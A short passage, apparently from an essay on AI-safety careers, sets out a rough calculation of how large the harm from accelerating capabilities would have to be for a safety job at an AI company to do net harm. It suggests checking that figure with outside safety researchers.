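An employer can't tell the candidate what h is, because it depends on how dangerous faster progress is and how much good the safety work will do. But the candidate can work out how high h would have to be for the job to do net harm. If the answers suggest that m, r and i add up to 0.2, h would have to be above 5, meaning that the harm from a year of capabilities work is more than five times the good from the candidate's own work. The candidate would do better to ask safety researchers outside the company, including some who think nobody should work there, whether that is plausible.
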